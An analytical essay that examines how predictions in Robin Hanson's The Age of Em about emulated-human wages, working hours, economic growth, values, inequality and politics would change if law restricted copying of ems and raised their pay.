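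The stable American average is a poor guide to ems because nearly all ems who haven't retired already work, leaving no large group to join the workforce. Men's shorter hours are a closer comparison. The finding about regulation may be more useful, because a government able to restrict copying could presumably also enforce a maximum working day. If it did, ems might work much less than they would choose to.

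All of these surveys cover whole populations, but employers would copy only a few people from the extreme end. The average response to a pay rise is weak evidence about someone who chooses to keep working 80 hours a week at a high wage. It would be a good guide only if the people copied were fairly ordinary, as they would have to be if the law allowed only one or ten copies of each original human.

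### Who gets the places?

Under free copying, copies of a few willing people can fill every job, so nobody has to persuade ems to work hard. At a wage of $2, an em that works six hours a day falls $12 short of its daily hardware cost, so it can't afford to keep running.

At $10 it can, unless it has to compete for a place. Suppose the law limits copying with permits that anyone can bid for. This is the most that an em could pay for one and still cover its hardware:

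| Hours worked per subjective day | For a permit to run for a day | For a permit to work for an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | $96 | $8 |
| 8 | $56 | $7 |
| 6 | $36 | $6 |
| 2.4 | nothing | nothing |

The 12-hour em wins both auctions. If many equally hard-working ems bid, the winner spends nearly all the extra pay on the permit and has to work 12 hours a day to survive, as in Hanson's book.

Scarcity also makes hard workers more valuable. If an employer holds a permit to run one em, replacing a six-hour worker with a 12-hour worker brings in an extra $60 a day, or about $2.2 million over a 100-year career. At a wage of $2 an hour, the same change brings in $12 a day. So an employer with few permits can afford to search and test much more carefully for people who love to work.

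If the government gives each em a permit that it can't sell or rent out, nobody can outbid the em for it, and the em can work 2.4 hours a day or 12. Selection could still depend on who receives the permits. A lottery among all humans would produce ems with roughly ordinary attitudes to work, while an official who ranked applicants by expected output would choose much the same people as an employer would. A clan that held the permits might or might not select for hard work, depending on whether it cared more about its total income or its members' free time.

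If ems owned permits that they could rent out, the owners would probably take a lot of leisure, and their tenants would live much like the ems in the book. An owner could earn $10 by working for an hour, or about $8 by renting the permit to another em for that hour, because other ems would accept $2 an hour and 12-hour days in order to exist. An hour off would therefore cost the owner only about $2.

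### Could competition produce ems that do nothing but work?

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, in *Book Review: Age of Em*, fears that the 12-hour day will give way to something worse. Hanson allows for mental tweaks, and Alexander expects these to include the equivalent of powerful stimulants, applied only to the parts of the brain where they help. An em has no body to damage, and a backup can replace any mind that goes wrong. Employers might also gain control of the brain's reward centres, so that an em felt pleasure only when it did its job. Alexander imagines workers who neither have nor want any thought beyond the task in front of them. He sees almost no interesting difference between their world and one where automated companies trade with each other and no people are left.

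In his Overcoming Bias post *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson replies that much of what looks like wasted time is useful. Workers who take breaks get more done, and this doesn't seem to depend much on how motivated they are. A wandering mind finds problems and opportunities that a focused one would miss. People who attend only to their immediate tasks often lose out to colleagues who build alliances, and love and sex can help maintain those relationships. He adds that Alexander has a demanding full-time job and still finds time to write long, careful essays, so many copies of him, pretty much as he is, would be in demand in an em economy.

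Alexander quotes the book's figures for breaks. Mental performance falls by about 0.1% for each minute of work and recovers by about 1% for each minute of rest. After an hour, a worker has lost about 6% and needs six minutes to recover it, which comes to roughly an hour of breaks in a 12-hour day.

Hanson has a good case that competition wouldn't produce thoughtless workers, at least while nobody understands minds well enough to rebuild them. But his argument is a reason to expect breaks and friendships only to the extent that they raise output. One reader of the reply was still unsure why ems would have any leisure, meaning time to spend as they chose, whether or not anyone would pay for it. If wages are low, there is no obvious reason they would, except that the very best ems might earn a small premium.

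High wages help an em if it controls its own permit and its own mind. It can then refuse a stimulant, produce a little less, and still earn several times what it costs to run. If an employer controls the em's mind, high wages leave the em worse off. A tweak that raises output by 10% is worth 20 cents an hour when labour sells for $2 an hour and $1 an hour when it sells for $10, so the employer gains five times as much by using it.

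### Why would a career end?

Hanson expects careers to end because minds wear out, as old programs do. Each time programmers adapt a program to new circumstances, they tie more of its parts together. Eventually, changing one part means changing many others, and it becomes cheaper to write a new program. He thinks brains also become inflexible as they adapt to particular surroundings, so within a few subjective centuries an em can no longer compete with younger ones.

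Lemire (2015), a post on the computer scientist Daniel Lemire's blog, generalizes this into a law that any software system, including an advanced intelligence, becomes less flexible and more fragile with time. The post suggests that one could defend the law by analogy with human ageing. This is weak support, because a human brain also deteriorates physically, and an emulated brain needn't. Nobody has lived for 200 years with a healthy brain, so we don't know how much of the decline comes from experience alone. In *Software Rot & the Economics of Code* (2025), a podcast interview, Hanson still argues that large programs inevitably rot, and discusses whether languages and corporations do as well. It seems plausible that minds rot too, but the figure of a few centuries is a guess.

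Wages don't directly affect how long a career lasts, since a well-paid mind would lose flexibility just as a poorly paid one would. But they could have an indirect effect by changing how many hours ems work. If every kind of experience makes a mind less flexible, an em loses flexibility during leisure too. An em that lasts 300 years would then supply about 1.3 million hours of work at 12 hours a day, but only about 263,000 at 2.4. If only the experience of doing the job counts, an em with short days could stay employable for much longer.

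### What happens when a worker needs replacing?

A kilo-em runs at 1,000 times human speed, so a 300-year career lasts about 110 calendar days. Keeping one job filled for a calendar year takes 3.3 such careers. With free copying this is hardly a problem, because the clan loads a younger copy and trains it. But if the law requires a permit for every new em, filling a billion jobs would use about 3.3 billion permits a year. A government that issued a billion permits and then stopped would have no working kilo-ems left after four months, unless some had started late.

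Employers would then try to make each career last. An em whose mind has stiffened might produce 20% less than a fresh copy. If it works 12 hours a day, its hardware costs $2 per hour worked. If fresh copies earn $2 an hour, the old em earns $1.60 and can't cover that cost. If fresh copies earn $10, it earns $8 and has $6 left after paying for hardware. Its employer has no reason to retire it if replacing it would use up another scarce permit. But if the old em's permit passes to the replacement, the employer can switch to an em that has $8 left, and the old em loses its job almost as soon as it would under free copying.

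Backups complicate the count. An em near the end of its career could stop and restart from a copy saved at the age of 50, losing all memory since then. If the law treats the restored em as the same person, one permit could last forever. If it treats the em as a new person, an em whose computer breaks down would need a new permit even to restart from a five-minute-old backup. Lawmakers would have to decide how old a backup can be, somewhere between five minutes and two centuries, before the restored em counts as a new person.

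These rules also affect how old the typical worker is. Hanson expects most ems to be near the most productive age for their job, often 50 or more, because employers copy workers at their peak. The peak differs by occupation, and Hanson cites research that novelists who work by experiment do their best work between about 38 and 50, and those who start from a clear concept between about 29 and 40. Employers could still keep everyone near the peak if permits passed freely from one copy to the next. If each permit had to cover a whole career from age 20 to 320, the average worker would be about 170.

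### Retirement

Reason describes ems being erased once they are too inflexible to earn their subsistence, but Hanson expects many to retire to a slower speed, which is very cheap. In an example from Alexander's review, an em has saved only $10, and running at normal speed costs $100 a year. Running at a thousandth of that speed costs 10 cents a year, which the $10 can earn at 1% interest. The em can then run indefinitely, although it experiences only about one week every 20 years. The cost of memory, which doesn't fall with speed, would make this harder. Alexander also describes a lottery in which thousands of copies pool their savings and all but one end, leaving the survivor with enough to live on.

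A serious drawback of slow retirement is that the outside world changes very quickly from the retiree's point of view. Alexander suggests that a war might destroy the data centre within a couple of the retiree's subjective minutes. Hanson also thinks the instability of em civilisation would limit slow retirees' life expectancy.

An em that kept most of a high wage wouldn't need to slow down when it retired. If it had about $3.5 million left after expenses from a 100-year career, that would pay for another 400 subjective years, even without interest. It could live those years at full speed if the law required a permit only for working hours. At 1,000 times human speed, they would take less than five calendar months. A retiree at human speed would experience only a year or two before the em era ended.

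## Would the economy still double every few weeks?

Hanson expects the em era to last only a year or two because he thinks the economy would double about once a month. He expects such fast growth mainly because factories could make workers as fast as they make machines. Today a company that doubles its machines also needs more people to run them, and factories can't make people. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, an essay about AI and robots rather than ems, Binder (2026) says this limits investment. People consume about four fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment, because extra factories would have nobody to staff them. Ems run on computers, so a factory that makes computers also adds to the workforce.

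In his Angle Journal article, Hanson compares this with earlier eras. Farmers could easily increase their numbers but ran short of good land. Industrial societies have enough land and can build machines quickly, but they run short of skilled workers, so most of their growth has had to come from better technology. An em economy would not run short of land or skilled workers for a while, so it could grow by making more of everything.

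### Where does the month come from?

The book has two estimates, which Caplan quotes in his Econlib review. The first starts from 3D printers that can print about half of their own parts in three days. If the other half took equally long, a printer could copy itself in a week, and if it took ten times longer, in about five weeks. This is at the fast end of other estimates. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* estimates that such printers would take one to three months to replicate, and a typical industrial park or machine shop would take months to a year.

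The second estimate assumes that the next jump in the growth rate will be about as large as earlier ones. *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, a post on Hanson's blog, gives rough doubling times for human economies and for the animal brains and genomes that came before them. The last column below divides today's doubling time of 15 years by the size of each jump.

| Jump | Doubling time before and after | Factor | Next doubling time if the factor repeats |
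|---|---|---|---|
| Genomes to animal brains | 500 million to 30 million years | 17 | 11 months |
| Animal brains to foragers | 30 million to 250,000 years | 120 | 6 to 7 weeks |
| Foragers to farmers | 250,000 to 1,000 years | 250 | 3 weeks |
| Farmers to industry | 1,000 to 15 years | 67 | 12 weeks |

The book uses only the last two jumps and gets a doubling time of one week to one month, somewhat shorter than these round numbers imply. Hanson rightly calls this a weak clue, but he considers it one of the few concrete ones available and settles on a month.

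### What happens if the workforce stops growing?

Suppose output is Y = A × Kᵃ × L¹⁻ᵃ, where K is capital, L is effective labour, A is the level of technology, and a is a number between 0 and 1. If factories make ems and machines in step, L is always some fixed multiple c of K, and the formula becomes

Y = A × c¹⁻ᵃ × K

Doubling the capital now doubles output, however much capital there already is. Economists call this an AK model. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) interprets A in the simplest version as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. Such an economy keeps growing exponentially even if nobody invents anything.

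If L is fixed and a is 1/3, doubling the capital raises output by only 26%. Capital can't outgrow the output that pays for it forever, so in the long run both grow at the same rate, g. The formula then requires g = (growth of A) + a × g, which gives

g = (growth of A) / (1 − a)

If technology improves by 1% a year, output grows by 1.5% a year and doubles in about 46 years. That is slower than today's economy, which also gains workers. If the workforce also grew by 1.5% a year, output would grow by 3% a year.

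Growth would take years to fall to 1.5%. Suppose the economy is doubling every month under free copying when a government freezes the amount of em labour. Suppose also that people reinvest all output and nothing wears out. If a is 1/3 and wages equal hardware cost, a third of all capital is machines and the rest is em hardware. After the freeze, all new investment goes into machines. Output first doubles in about two months, and the next three doublings take about nine months, three years and more than 11 years.

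The freeze also raises wages quickly. After two months, the same number of ems have eight times as many machines to work with. Each em earns twice as much, while the return on capital has fallen to a quarter of its starting level, taking hardware rent down by the same proportion. The wage ratio has therefore risen from 1 to 8.

### What if the limit grows with the economy?

The wage ratio would rise past 8 if the freeze continued. To hold it at 10, the government would have to let labour grow at the same rate as capital from then on, and returns would again stop diminishing. Growth would still be slower than under free copying because each machine would have fewer ems to run it. It would be even slower if ems spent their high wages instead of investing them.

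The table below uses the same formula to estimate roughly how much slower the economy would grow. It assumes that a is 1/3 and that the economy would double every month if copying were free and everything were reinvested.

| Wage ratio | Doubling time if ems reinvest their surplus | Doubling time if ems spend it all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 month | 1 month |
| 4 | 1.3 months | 2.5 months |
| 10 | 1.9 months | 4.6 months |
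| 100 | 7 months | 22 months |

So high wages are compatible with very fast growth, as long as the number of workers can keep rising. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the series of posts behind Binder's essay, offers some support for this. It uses American data on what industries buy from one another to calculate how fast a fully automated economy could grow. With factories running around the clock, a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and computing lengthens the doubling time from about 11 months to 18. This slowdown is smaller than the one in the last column of the table, partly because machine labour is so cheap in the series' calculations that it remains affordable at ten times the cost.

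For growth, the kind of law therefore matters more than how much it raises wages. A minimum wage of ten times hardware cost would let employers keep adding ems as the economy grew, but a fixed number of permits for subjective hours would not. To keep pace, a government would have to double the total number of permits every two to five months, and it may be hard to persuade voters to accept that if they wanted a limit because they thought there were too many ems.

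If only the number of ems were limited, employers could still run each em up to 1,000 times faster. That is equivalent to ten doublings of labour, so it could postpone the slowdown by about ten months. Research may also speed up. If that raised the growth of A to 10% a year, output would double in less than five years even with labour fixed.

### What did Hanson's 2001 model assume?

The model Hanson published in 2001 predicts slower growth than his book, but its doubling time still falls from 16 years to 18 months once machines can replace workers. In its production function, labour has an exponent of 0.25, ordinary computers 0.02 and all other capital 0.5. These add up to 0.77, so doubling every input raises output by only about 71%. It assumes that the human population grows by 1.5% a year, general technology improves by 1% a year, and computer prices halve every two years, a continuous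 rate of decline of about 35% a year. It also assumes that capital never wears out and new machines start work immediately.

While humans do the work, growth is

(0.01 + 0.25 × 0.015 + 0.02 × 0.35) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) = 4.3% a year

Once machines can do it, labour becomes another thing made of computers. Its 0.25 joins the computers' 0.02, and growth becomes

(0.01 + 0.27 × 0.35) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) = 45% a year

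Nearly all of this comes from falling computer prices. If prices stayed constant, the second line would give 0.01/0.23, which is 4.3% again. The 2001 model doesn't really support the book's claim that factories could produce monthly doublings simply by copying themselves, because its returns diminish too quickly.

Restricting copying greatly slows growth in this model too. If the law fixes the amount of labour, cheaper computers no longer add to growth through the 0.25, and there is no population growth to add. The economy then grows about 3.5% a year and doubles in roughly 20 years.

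Hanson also found that the doubling time is 27 months instead of 18 if some jobs remain exclusively human and keep a share of 0.05. If he raises the exponents by 20% and lowers technology growth so that the human economy still grows at its usual rate, the doubling time falls to under six months. In a version where technology improves with experience, reducing the human exponent from 0.25 to 0.241 shortens the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and at 0.24 growth accelerates without limit. The model is so sensitive to these settings that I would be wary of any exact number from it.

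### Would bottlenecks stop it anyway?

Caplan calls monthly doubling the craziest claim in the book. He thinks hundreds of bottlenecks would prevent it even if copying were free, and that zoning alone might be enough. Even the friendliest governments have plenty of rules, especially for technologies that threaten people in power, and some natural resources and locations would run short. If ems were bad at any crucial task, humans would have to do it at human speed. Caplan would be amazed if ems even doubled the growth rate, and in a follow-up on Econlib (2016) he says the world economy will never double in a year, let alone a month.

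Hanson replies on Overcoming Bias that the same argument would have ruled out the jumps from foraging to farming and from farming to industry. Obstacles probably delayed both, but people eventually overcame them. He expects regulation to delay the em economy too, and his book describes what happens afterwards. He also asks whether every government would keep its obstacles when removing them might let one city or nation dominate the world.

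The historical pattern is a good answer to the claim that growth can't jump, but it doesn't show that the next jump leads to a doubling time of a month. Physical bottlenecks matter more for estimating the doubling time.

Land and raw materials seem likely to constrain growth only weakly at first. Trammell and Korinek put natural resources' share of income below 5%. With a share of exactly 5% and a fixed supply, each doubling of everything else would reduce output per unit of capital by about 3.5%. After 12 doublings, a doubling time of one month would lengthen to a month and a half. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* objects that AK models break down if the exponent on capital is even slightly below 1. That objection holds in the long run. With technology improving by 1% a year, a 5% share for land eventually brings growth down to 20% a year. But if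 the era lasted only a year or two, it could end before this mattered much.

Energy might run short sooner. Human energy use is less than one five-thousandth of the solar energy that reaches the Earth's surface, according to Trammell and Korinek. If it were exactly one five-thousandth and doubled every month, it would equal all of that solar energy in just over a year.

Construction delays are a more immediate problem. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, which *The AI Industrial Explosion* treats as close to current best practice. An economy that doubled every month would grow about 46-fold in that time. If all new capital took three months to start producing, it would have to be eight times as productive to sustain monthly doubling as it would without the delay.

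Allowing for these delays, costlier mining and a switch away from fossil fuels, the series estimates that a fully automated economy using present methods could double in about 9 to 14 months. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* lowers this to 4 to 8 months by assuming cheaper equipment, no offices or other things that only human workers need, and a return to some older production methods that need less capital. A commenter on that part got five weeks by also assuming factories five times smaller, since many industrial processes run faster at small scale. Smaller factories might suit kilo-ems, which have tiny bodies.

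Binder also answers Caplan's point about tasks that only humans can do. If machines could do 19 tasks in 20, people could move to the last one, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. At one doubling a month, though, production would reach that limit in little more than four months. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, argue more broadly that such "weak links" hold back explosive growth.

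Free copying could plausibly double the economy in a year or less, but doubling it every few weeks would require much faster construction than anyone has managed. If free copying doubled the economy every year, a wage ratio of 10 with a growing workforce would double it every two to five years, which is still much faster than today. If Caplan is right, growth would be slow with or without a limit on copying, and the limit would reduce growth much less.

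Fast growth would also make a limit on copying harder to maintain. Suppose a country with 1% of world output allowed free copying and doubled its output every month, while everyone else kept labour fixed and barely grew. It would overtake the rest of the world combined in about seven months. Other governments would almost certainly notice, because new factories and power stations are much harder to hide than a few illegal ems, but they would have to act quickly.

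### What else depends on fast growth?

The prediction of a short em era depends on fast doubling. Hanson expects each era to last for a similar number of doublings, and farming lasted for about ten. Ten doublings would take ten months if the economy doubled every month, but 460 years if it doubled every 46 years. Under a fixed limit on labour, an em who retired to human speed might have centuries of the em era left.

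Hanson's prediction that ems will put up buildings that don't last as long as ours and use more things only once also depends on fast growth. If investors can double their money every month, a machine that works for six months is worth 98% as much as an equally productive one that lasts forever, so almost nobody would pay extra for durability. At an interest rate of 5% a year, the six-month machine is worth only about 2.5% as much. If labour were fixed and returns fell back to ordinary levels, ems would build things to last.

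Hanson also expects innovation to matter less to ems than it does to people now, because their economy can grow by adding workers and machines. A fixed limit on labour would reverse this prediction, because better technology would then be the only lasting source of growth.

Slower growth would reduce the pressure to produce goods very locally but not remove it, because the speed of ems also creates that pressure. If investments double every month, a month at sea costs a cargo's owner as much in lost returns as the cargo is worth. At 5% growth a year, the same delay costs about 0.4% of the cargo's value, so steel and other bulk goods could travel long distances again. But deliveries would still seem very slow to a kilo-em, so anything urgent would have to come from nearby however slowly the economy grew.

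Running ems faster does little for growth by itself, since their cost rises in proportion, but it makes growth seem slower to them. At 1.5% a year, the economy would grow by only about 0.15% during a kilo-em's career of 100 subjective years, and would take 46,000 subjective years to double. Farming economies doubled about every 900 years, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, so this em economy would seem far more stagnant to its workers than farming economies did to farmers.

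## Would values, pay and politics still look as predicted?

Even if their world changed slowly, well-paid ems would be far richer than farmers were. Hanson expects ems to think like farmers mainly because he expects them to be poor, so high pay would weaken his prediction about their values.

### Why would low pay bring back farmers' values?

In the book's *Introduction*, Hanson describes foragers as people who shared their big game, played a lot, and had strong norms against bragging and bossing others about. Farming required people to stay in one place, do harder and duller work, guard their property, obey superiors and fight wars. Hanson thinks this never came to feel natural, and that farming societies enforced it through pressure to conform and religions with moralising gods. The pressure worked because people had a lot to fear. Industry made many people rich enough to fear less, so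 they drifted back towards foragers' habits. Ems whose pay barely covered their hardware would again have a lot to fear.

Consistent with this, rich elites in the farming era often took up forager-like habits in leisure, art and sex. Work is an exception, since modern employees accept more orders and ranking than most farmers would have. Hanson argues that they couldn't earn modern incomes otherwise. By the same reasoning, a well-paid em would probably take up forager-like habits at home well before it did so at work.

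Hanson's earlier post, *Forage vs Farm Future*, gives a second reason that doesn't depend on pay. Farming cultures made people live in ways that felt unnatural, and em life would be even stranger, so the same methods might be useful again. For example, religious ems might more easily accept deletion when a better version of themselves became available. A commenter doubted this because a religious em might worry about damnation.

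### Do people's values change when they get rich?

In *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, Caplan objects that income and conservatism are almost uncorrelated. He thinks it more accurate to call rich people and rich societies socially more liberal but economically more conservative. Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias that he had cited studies showing strong correlations between nations' wealth and culture, and had explained which kind of conservatism he meant. Caplan answered on Econlib that most people use the word differently, so the book confuses its readers.

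Hanson and Caplan disagree less than it seems. Most of the farmer values on Hanson's list, such as religion and order, are social, and Caplan accepts that social conservatism declines with wealth. A measure that mixes social and economic views can easily miss that decline. A literature review quoted by Econlib found that people with more education tend to be less conservative socially but more conservative economically, so the two can cancel out.

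But Caplan's point does weaken one of Hanson's predictions, that ems will care less about sharing than people do now. If wealth makes people less keen on redistribution, well-paid ems might care no more about it than poor ones.

Lotteries are a cleaner test than surveys of how money changes people's views, because chance decides who gets the money. Powdthavee and Oswald's *Does Money Make People Right-Wing and Inegalitarian?* found that British winners tended to switch to a right-wing party and become less egalitarian, and that bigger wins had bigger effects. *Pocketbook Politics*, a 2024 study of Swedish winners, found that large prizes made people more hostile to taxes on wealth, property and inheritance. It found no evidence that the money changed their moral values or their belief that hard work leads to success.

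These results count against the idea that people relax their morals as soon as they get rich. They count less against the idea that values change slowly, as children grow up in a richer society. But ems have very few children. Most would remember growing up as one of the small number of people scanned, and would keep that person's values. If wealth affects values only during childhood, em wages, high or low, might have little effect on them, and Hanson's poor ems wouldn't adopt farmers' values unless employers or clans selected for those values.

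### What do differences between countries show?

Comparisons between nations support Hanson more. In *Worldwide divergence of values*, Jackson and Medvedev (2024) analysed surveys of about 406,000 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022, and found that countries with similar income per head held similar values throughout. *Cultures and Persons*, a review of research on culture, describes work by political scientist Christian Welzel on 49 nations. Welzel found that richer countries later moved further towards "emancipative" values, which favour individual freedom over obedience. But he also found that countries where these values were stronger later grew richer, so wealth is only part of the explanation. He had to extrapolate some scores because many countries had missed the early surveys.

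The same surveys also give reason for caution, because countries' values have moved apart. Jackson and Medvedev found that 27 of 40 values diverged, most sharply those about tolerance and obedience. Between each country's first survey and the latest round, the share of people who named obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39% to 18% in Australia and rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan. Support for emancipative values rose in Europe and the Americas but stayed about the same in Asia, although many Asian countries became much richer.

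Talhelm (2026) suggests in *Is modernization widening cultural differences?* that wealth sometimes strengthens people's existing values, because they spend their new resources on what they already believed in. If that is right, the values of rich ems would depend a lot on whom employers had copied. A devout clan with money might build virtual cathedrals, for example. Rigoli (2025) found in *Modernization and ideological polarization on a global scale* that rich countries were more divided over abortion and divorce, while poor countries were more divided over economics, gender equality and immigration.

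Hanson tested his theory in *Staying Like Foragers* (2026) by having three language models each list 100 cultural changes in the West for each of four periods, then judge whether each change was towards forager or farmer ways. Excluding changes they couldn't classify, the models scored 89% of those in the last century as towards forager ways, compared with 59% and 65% in the two centuries before that, and 37% from 1400 to 1726, before industrial wealth. This timing roughly fits the theory. But the same models chose and scored the changes, and they may well have learned the theory from their training data. Hanson adds that better communication and more education also help explain the recent trend.

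All this makes a general return to farmers' values unlikely at a wage ratio of 10. Ems might even go further towards forager values than people in rich countries have, since they would have little to fear from illness or old age. But they would need to own their permits, because an em that rents one would have to fear losing its place to another bidder.

High wages would probably also bring back some showing off. Hanson expects ems to do less of it than we do, partly because they are poor and partly because they know each other's clans so well. He thinks wealth helps explain why Americans now spend so much on things like education, which rose from 2% of national output in 1900 to 8%. Well-paid ems could afford such spending too, though others would still know from their clan roughly how clever they are.

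### Traits that come from choosing productive people

In the book, Hanson also expects ems to be conscientious, gritty, agreeable, extraverted, religious and married, and to get up early. He argues that people like this are more productive, so employers would copy them more. In his exchange with Caplan on Overcoming Bias, he says the most productive people alive today are the best guide to what ems would be like. He also expects some of these traits because most ems would be subjectively old, and people tend to become more conscientious, more agreeable and less neurotic with age.

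Neither reason depends on low pay, so these traits would persist under a copying limit with tradable permits, but a limit of one copy per original would make them less common.

Hanson expects ems to be religious for two reasons. The first is that they might be religious because they are poor, which would no longer apply with higher wages. The second is that religious people might work better. This relies on studies of today's workers, and a habit that helps the average worker needn't be common among the best thousand people in the world. I expect conscientious ems at any wage, but I'm much less sure about religious ones.

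### Would a lawyer earn more than a janitor?

Hanson expects nearly all paid ems to earn about the same per subjective minute. In a book passage quoted by Econlib, he explains that employers now hire fewer lawyers relative to janitors because lawyers are expensive. If a lawyer em and a janitor em each cost $1 an hour to run, free copying would lower both wages to about $1 an hour, and employers would use more lawyers and fewer janitors than they do today.

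A limit on total labour doesn't restore the difference in pay between jobs if people can trade permits. If lawyers earned $12 and janitors $8, permit holders would run more lawyers and fewer janitors until both earned $10. Pay would be as equal as in the book, but ten times higher.

Pay differences return if each em owns a non-transferable permit, because nobody can then make another lawyer. Suppose again that each doubling in the number of tax lawyers cuts their pay by 30%. If only a quarter as many tax lawyers own permits as employers would hire at $10 an hour, their wage is about $20 an hour.

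Many janitors would then want to become tax lawyers. A kilo-em could finish a three-year law course in just over a calendar day, so the shortage might end within a week. The course would still take three years of the em's life. At 12 hours a day and $10 an hour, the em would give up about $131,000 in wages. An extra 30 cents an hour over a 100-year career would repay that. Long careers therefore keep the extra pay for schooling small, even when labour is scarce.

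Talent is different because nobody can teach it. If the law allowed a billion ems and only one copy of each original, the same estimates of ability as before imply that the best worker would be about 3.5 times as productive as the least able one hired, and would earn about 3.5 times as much if pay followed productivity. With a million copies allowed per original, the ratio would fall to about 1.3.

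Bet On It quotes Hanson as expecting few humans to earn wages except by working directly for other humans. If em labour cost $10 an hour instead of $1, a human who did an hour's work as well as an em could charge nearly $10, except in jobs that need an em's speed.

### Why might wealth be unequal even if pay is equal?

Hanson expects ems to differ much more in speed, lifespan and wealth than in pay. In *The Future of Inequality*, he argues that very long lives would make wealth more unequal because some ems would last much longer than others. Among the rich today, each doubling of wealth cuts the number of people who have that much by about 62%. He expects the cut to be only 50% among ems, which means more very large fortunes. If these patterns applied to a whole population of a billion, the richest 1% would own about 27% of all wealth with the 62% cut and 78% with the 50% cut.

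A simple example shows how lifespans could do this. Suppose that every 100 subjective years, half the ems who save end or spend everything, while the others' savings double compared with the average. Half as many ems then reach each further doubling.

That example doesn't include wages, but an em needs spare income to start saving. At a wage ratio of 1, most ems have none, so wealth stays with clans, humans and anyone else who already owns capital. An em that clears $96 a day can build a fortune. High wages would therefore leave fewer ems with nothing, but they wouldn't prevent the largest fortunes.

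Slow growth would matter more. If a fixed limit on labour brought returns down to 5% a year, savings would double every 14 calendar years. A kilo-em would experience that as about 14,000 years, so hardly anyone would get rich just by outliving the others. Wealth would then depend mostly on who owned capital and permits at the start.

### Would faster ems still outrank slower ones?

High wages would not change Hanson's predictions about speed, class and status. He expects ems to form distinct classes by speed because their speeds would cluster, with each common speed about eight times the one below. Faster ems would have higher status, partly because bosses would run faster than the people they manage.

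Speed is a fairly weak way to show off when a subjective minute costs the same at any speed. Hanson expects ems to impress each other more with clever talk than with fast talk, because anyone can pay for speed. A limit on effective labour could make speed a stronger sign of status. If each subjective hour of work needs a permit, an em running eight times faster uses eight times as many permits per calendar day, so its speed shows how many permits it or its employer controls. If the law limited speed directly, running fast would become a legal privilege, a bit like a title. Rank might then matter more than in Hanson's book, even if rich ems were less inclined to respect it.

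### Who would have political power?

Shifting coalitions of clans could dominate the politics of em firms and cities, and Hanson expects this to make lobbying costly. Members of a clan have a lot in common and can organise easily. With 1,000 clans of equal size, a majority would need 501. But if the second-largest clan were half the size of the largest, the third-largest a third the size of the largest, and so on, the 24 largest would be enough. In *Rules*, Hanson suggests that today's courts ban hearsay partly to keep coalition politics out of their decisions, and that em courts may need stronger protection.

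Restricted copying would give the clans much more to fight over. When pay barely covers hardware, a clan gains little if the government lets it supply more workers. At a wage ratio of 10, the allocation of permits determines who receives about nine tenths of what employers pay. Hanson warns in the *Introduction* that if political power determines who may reproduce, selection favours people who are good at getting that power. After enough rounds of permit allocation, the largest clans might be copies of skilled lobbyists rather than skilled tax lawyers. A tight limit on copies per original would avoid this by keeping clans too small to have much political influence.

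Hanson also thinks strong central rulers would be more feasible among ems. A ruler one speed class above its citizens would have eight days to think for every one of theirs. It could put its own spurs in the posts that need the most trust, and use sealed safes to reassure people who doubted its intentions. None of this requires low wages. A law that counted every copy would restrict the ruler's use of spurs, but the ruler could exempt itself. Enforcing any limit on copying would also require surveillance of the kind that makes a government powerful. High wages make strong rule easier to run but perhaps harder to establish, because citizens with money and forager values might resist such a ruler more.

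Elections would need some protection against candidates who run extra ems for their votes. Under a rule of one em, one vote, a candidate could collect 1,000 votes by running 1,000 ems at human speed, for the cost of a single kilo-em, which runs 1,000 times faster. Hanson therefore considers weighting votes by speed, so that one kilo-em's vote counts as much as the votes of 1,000 human-speed ems. Officials would have to monitor ems closely to know how fast each was running.

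If the law limited how many ems could run at once, nobody could create voters at will, and giving each em one vote would be workable again. A limit on working hours alone wouldn't help, because people could still make ems that voted but never worked. In both cases, officials enforcing a limit on effective labour would already know most ems' speeds. That would make it easier to weight votes by speed, though this would be less necessary if the number of running ems were limited.

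These are the likely results if copying is restricted, the wage ratio is about 10, and ems keep most of the gap:

| Prediction | What it mainly depends on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ems return to farmers' values | Low pay | Mostly disappears and may partly reverse, except that ems may still care little about sharing |
| Ems are unusually conscientious | Selection and age | Survives unless the law allows very few copies per original |
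| Ems are unusually religious | Low pay and selection | Weakens |
| All skills earn about the same | Free choice of whom to copy | Survives if permits are tradable, reverses for rare talents if they aren't |
| Wealth is very unequal | Long lives and growing savings | Survives with fast growth, weakens with a fixed limit on labour |
| Faster ems rank higher | Speed | Survives and may strengthen |
| Coalitions of clans dominate politics | Many copies | Strengthens unless clans are tiny |
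| Rulers are stronger | Speed and copying | Survives and probably strengthens |
| Votes are weighted by speed | Cheap copies of voters | Weakens if the law limits the number of ems |
| Humans can hardly earn wages | Cheap em labour | Weakens |

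## How has the book's dependence on its premises been tested so far?

Hanson himself made the first attempt to test this dependence. Chapter 28 of *The Age of Em* changes the baseline scenario in 13 ways, one of which is a law that restricts copying. The others, which he lists in his chapter summaries, include faster progress in other kinds of artificial intelligence, many more viable clans, clans that break up, smaller cities, weaker computer security, minds that can merge, and stronger global governance. He discusses all 13 briefly, in a chapter that also covers trends during the em era, the transition to it, and what ems might imply about aliens.

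Hanson's summary mentions laws against copying but doesn't give his conclusion about them, and the publisher's extract from *Variations* covers only the trends. One of those trends depends directly on free copying. Hardware is the main cost of em labour, so Hanson expects wages to fall as computers get cheaper, and the em population (weighted by speed) to grow even faster than the economy. If labour were subject to a fixed limit, wages would rise and the population would stay the same.

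Hanson told Future Thinkers that even tenfold wages wouldn't change his picture very much. But in his summary of chapter 10, he writes that many legal systems could govern the creation of ems, and that the rest of the book depends mainly on people usually creating ems for jobs worth a few times their hardware cost. If the 20 remaining chapters depend mainly on that low ratio, raising wages tenfold ought to change a good deal.

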